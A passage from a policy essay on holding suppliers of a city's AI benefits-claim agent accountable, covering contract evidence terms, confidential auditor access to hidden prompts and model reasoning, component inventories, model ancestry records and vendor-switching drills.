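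A contract term requiring evidence is useful only if the evidence arrives. Zava recommends requesting one of the agent's summaries during the pilot and checking what is missing. A city could do this on a larger scale by choosing 50 past decisions at random and asking for the full input, the exact model version, and the source and date of every figure a tool returned. It would then count how many complete sets arrived within two weeks. If cities with the new terms received no more complete sets than cities without them, the terms would have raised legal costs without improving access to evidence.

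### Showing secrets to an auditor

If a supplier has the evidence but won't release it, an auditor could examine it in confidence. Casper and colleagues proposed doing this through restricted interfaces and visits to a developer's premises. UK AISI had access to the raw reasoning of closed models when it investigated the Mythos 5 incident. An auditor could read the provider's hidden message, confirm the version and tell the city whether either affected the refusal, without revealing anything the integrator's rivals could copy.

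Confidential access isn't practical for every claim, so auditors would have to review samples, serious complaints and patterns across many cases. They also need to be free to report what they find. If an auditor finds an instruction to favour "verified" sources in the hidden message but can't tell the city, the claimant is no better off.

The Coalition wanted contractors to be able to rely on providers' existing paperwork instead, such as SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and federal cloud authorisations. These cover security and related controls, so they are reasonable evidence that a provider protects payslips from theft, but a provider could hold all of them without knowing why its model refused a claim.

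To test whether confidential access is worthwhile, researchers could plant known faults in a provider's test system, including a biased hidden instruction and an unannounced version change. One team would have only a customer's access and logs, while a second would also have the auditor's access. If the access is worthwhile, the second team should find more faults without raising more false alarms. Providers would also want to know whether any protected material leaked during the trial.

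### Listing the components

An inventory would extend the House chairmen's "AI bill of materials" to an agent's frameworks and tools, listing the version and supplier of each. It is much cheaper than an audit, and the city can use it to identify whom to ask for evidence.

GSA's June draft asked contractors to disclose every language model "used or made available" in the work. The Coalition wanted to drop "or made available", because a large firm's staff may have access to dozens of models they never use on the contract. Dropping it seems reasonable as long as "used" includes models that a router or a tool calls in the background. If the income tool used a small language model to read payroll records, that model belongs on the list, even though the integrator might not know about it.

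A model's ancestry is harder to list. The Business Software Alliance points out that developers routinely adapt open models or train smaller ones to imitate them, and that the standard documentation often omits the original model. Traces of it may remain in the weights, but finding them can take forensic work with no certain answer. An inventory can therefore correctly list the parts a firm bought but be wrong about their origins.

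The city could check the first kind of entry by recording the agent's outgoing connections for a week and comparing them with the list. The integrator and the tool vendor would have to check their own systems, since the city can't see calls made on another company's servers. To check ancestry records, an investigator could prepare models with a known history, have suppliers document them by their usual methods, and count how many parent models the documents omit. Even a perfect list would be out of date the next time a router chose a new model, so each run's log still has to record the components used.

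### Choosing parts that can be replaced

A deployer that can leave a supplier doesn't have to accept that supplier's terms. To keep that option, it can choose an integrator that keeps prompts and logs in ordinary formats, connects to models through an interface that several providers support, and has a second income tool ready. The June draft supported this by requiring contractors to let agencies export their data, including interaction histories, in open or standard machine-readable formats. The Coalition asked GSA to accept whatever export tools a contractor already sells. Those tools would be adequate if they export the full input to each model call, but not if they export only the chat transcript.

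Building the agent from replaceable parts protects future claimants better than past ones. If the city changes model provider after the refusal, it may lose its only access to the old model. The new model will also produce different decisions on some claims, so the city has to test the whole agent again.

A city may have less choice of models than it seems. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined used one of three model families, and the companies behind all three now show customers summaries of the models' reasoning instead of the raw text. Switching among the three would not get a city the raw text. For that, the useful alternative is an open-weight model that the city or its integrator runs.

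A yearly switching drill would test whether the city could actually replace its model. The city would run 1,000 recent claims, with answers that caseworkers had checked, through the substitute model and measure the cost, the working days needed and the number of decisions that changed. It could then ask its current provider again for the disclosure the provider had refused. If buyers that had passed the drill got more evidence than similar buyers that hadn't, the ability to switch would be giving them bargaining power as well as a fallback.
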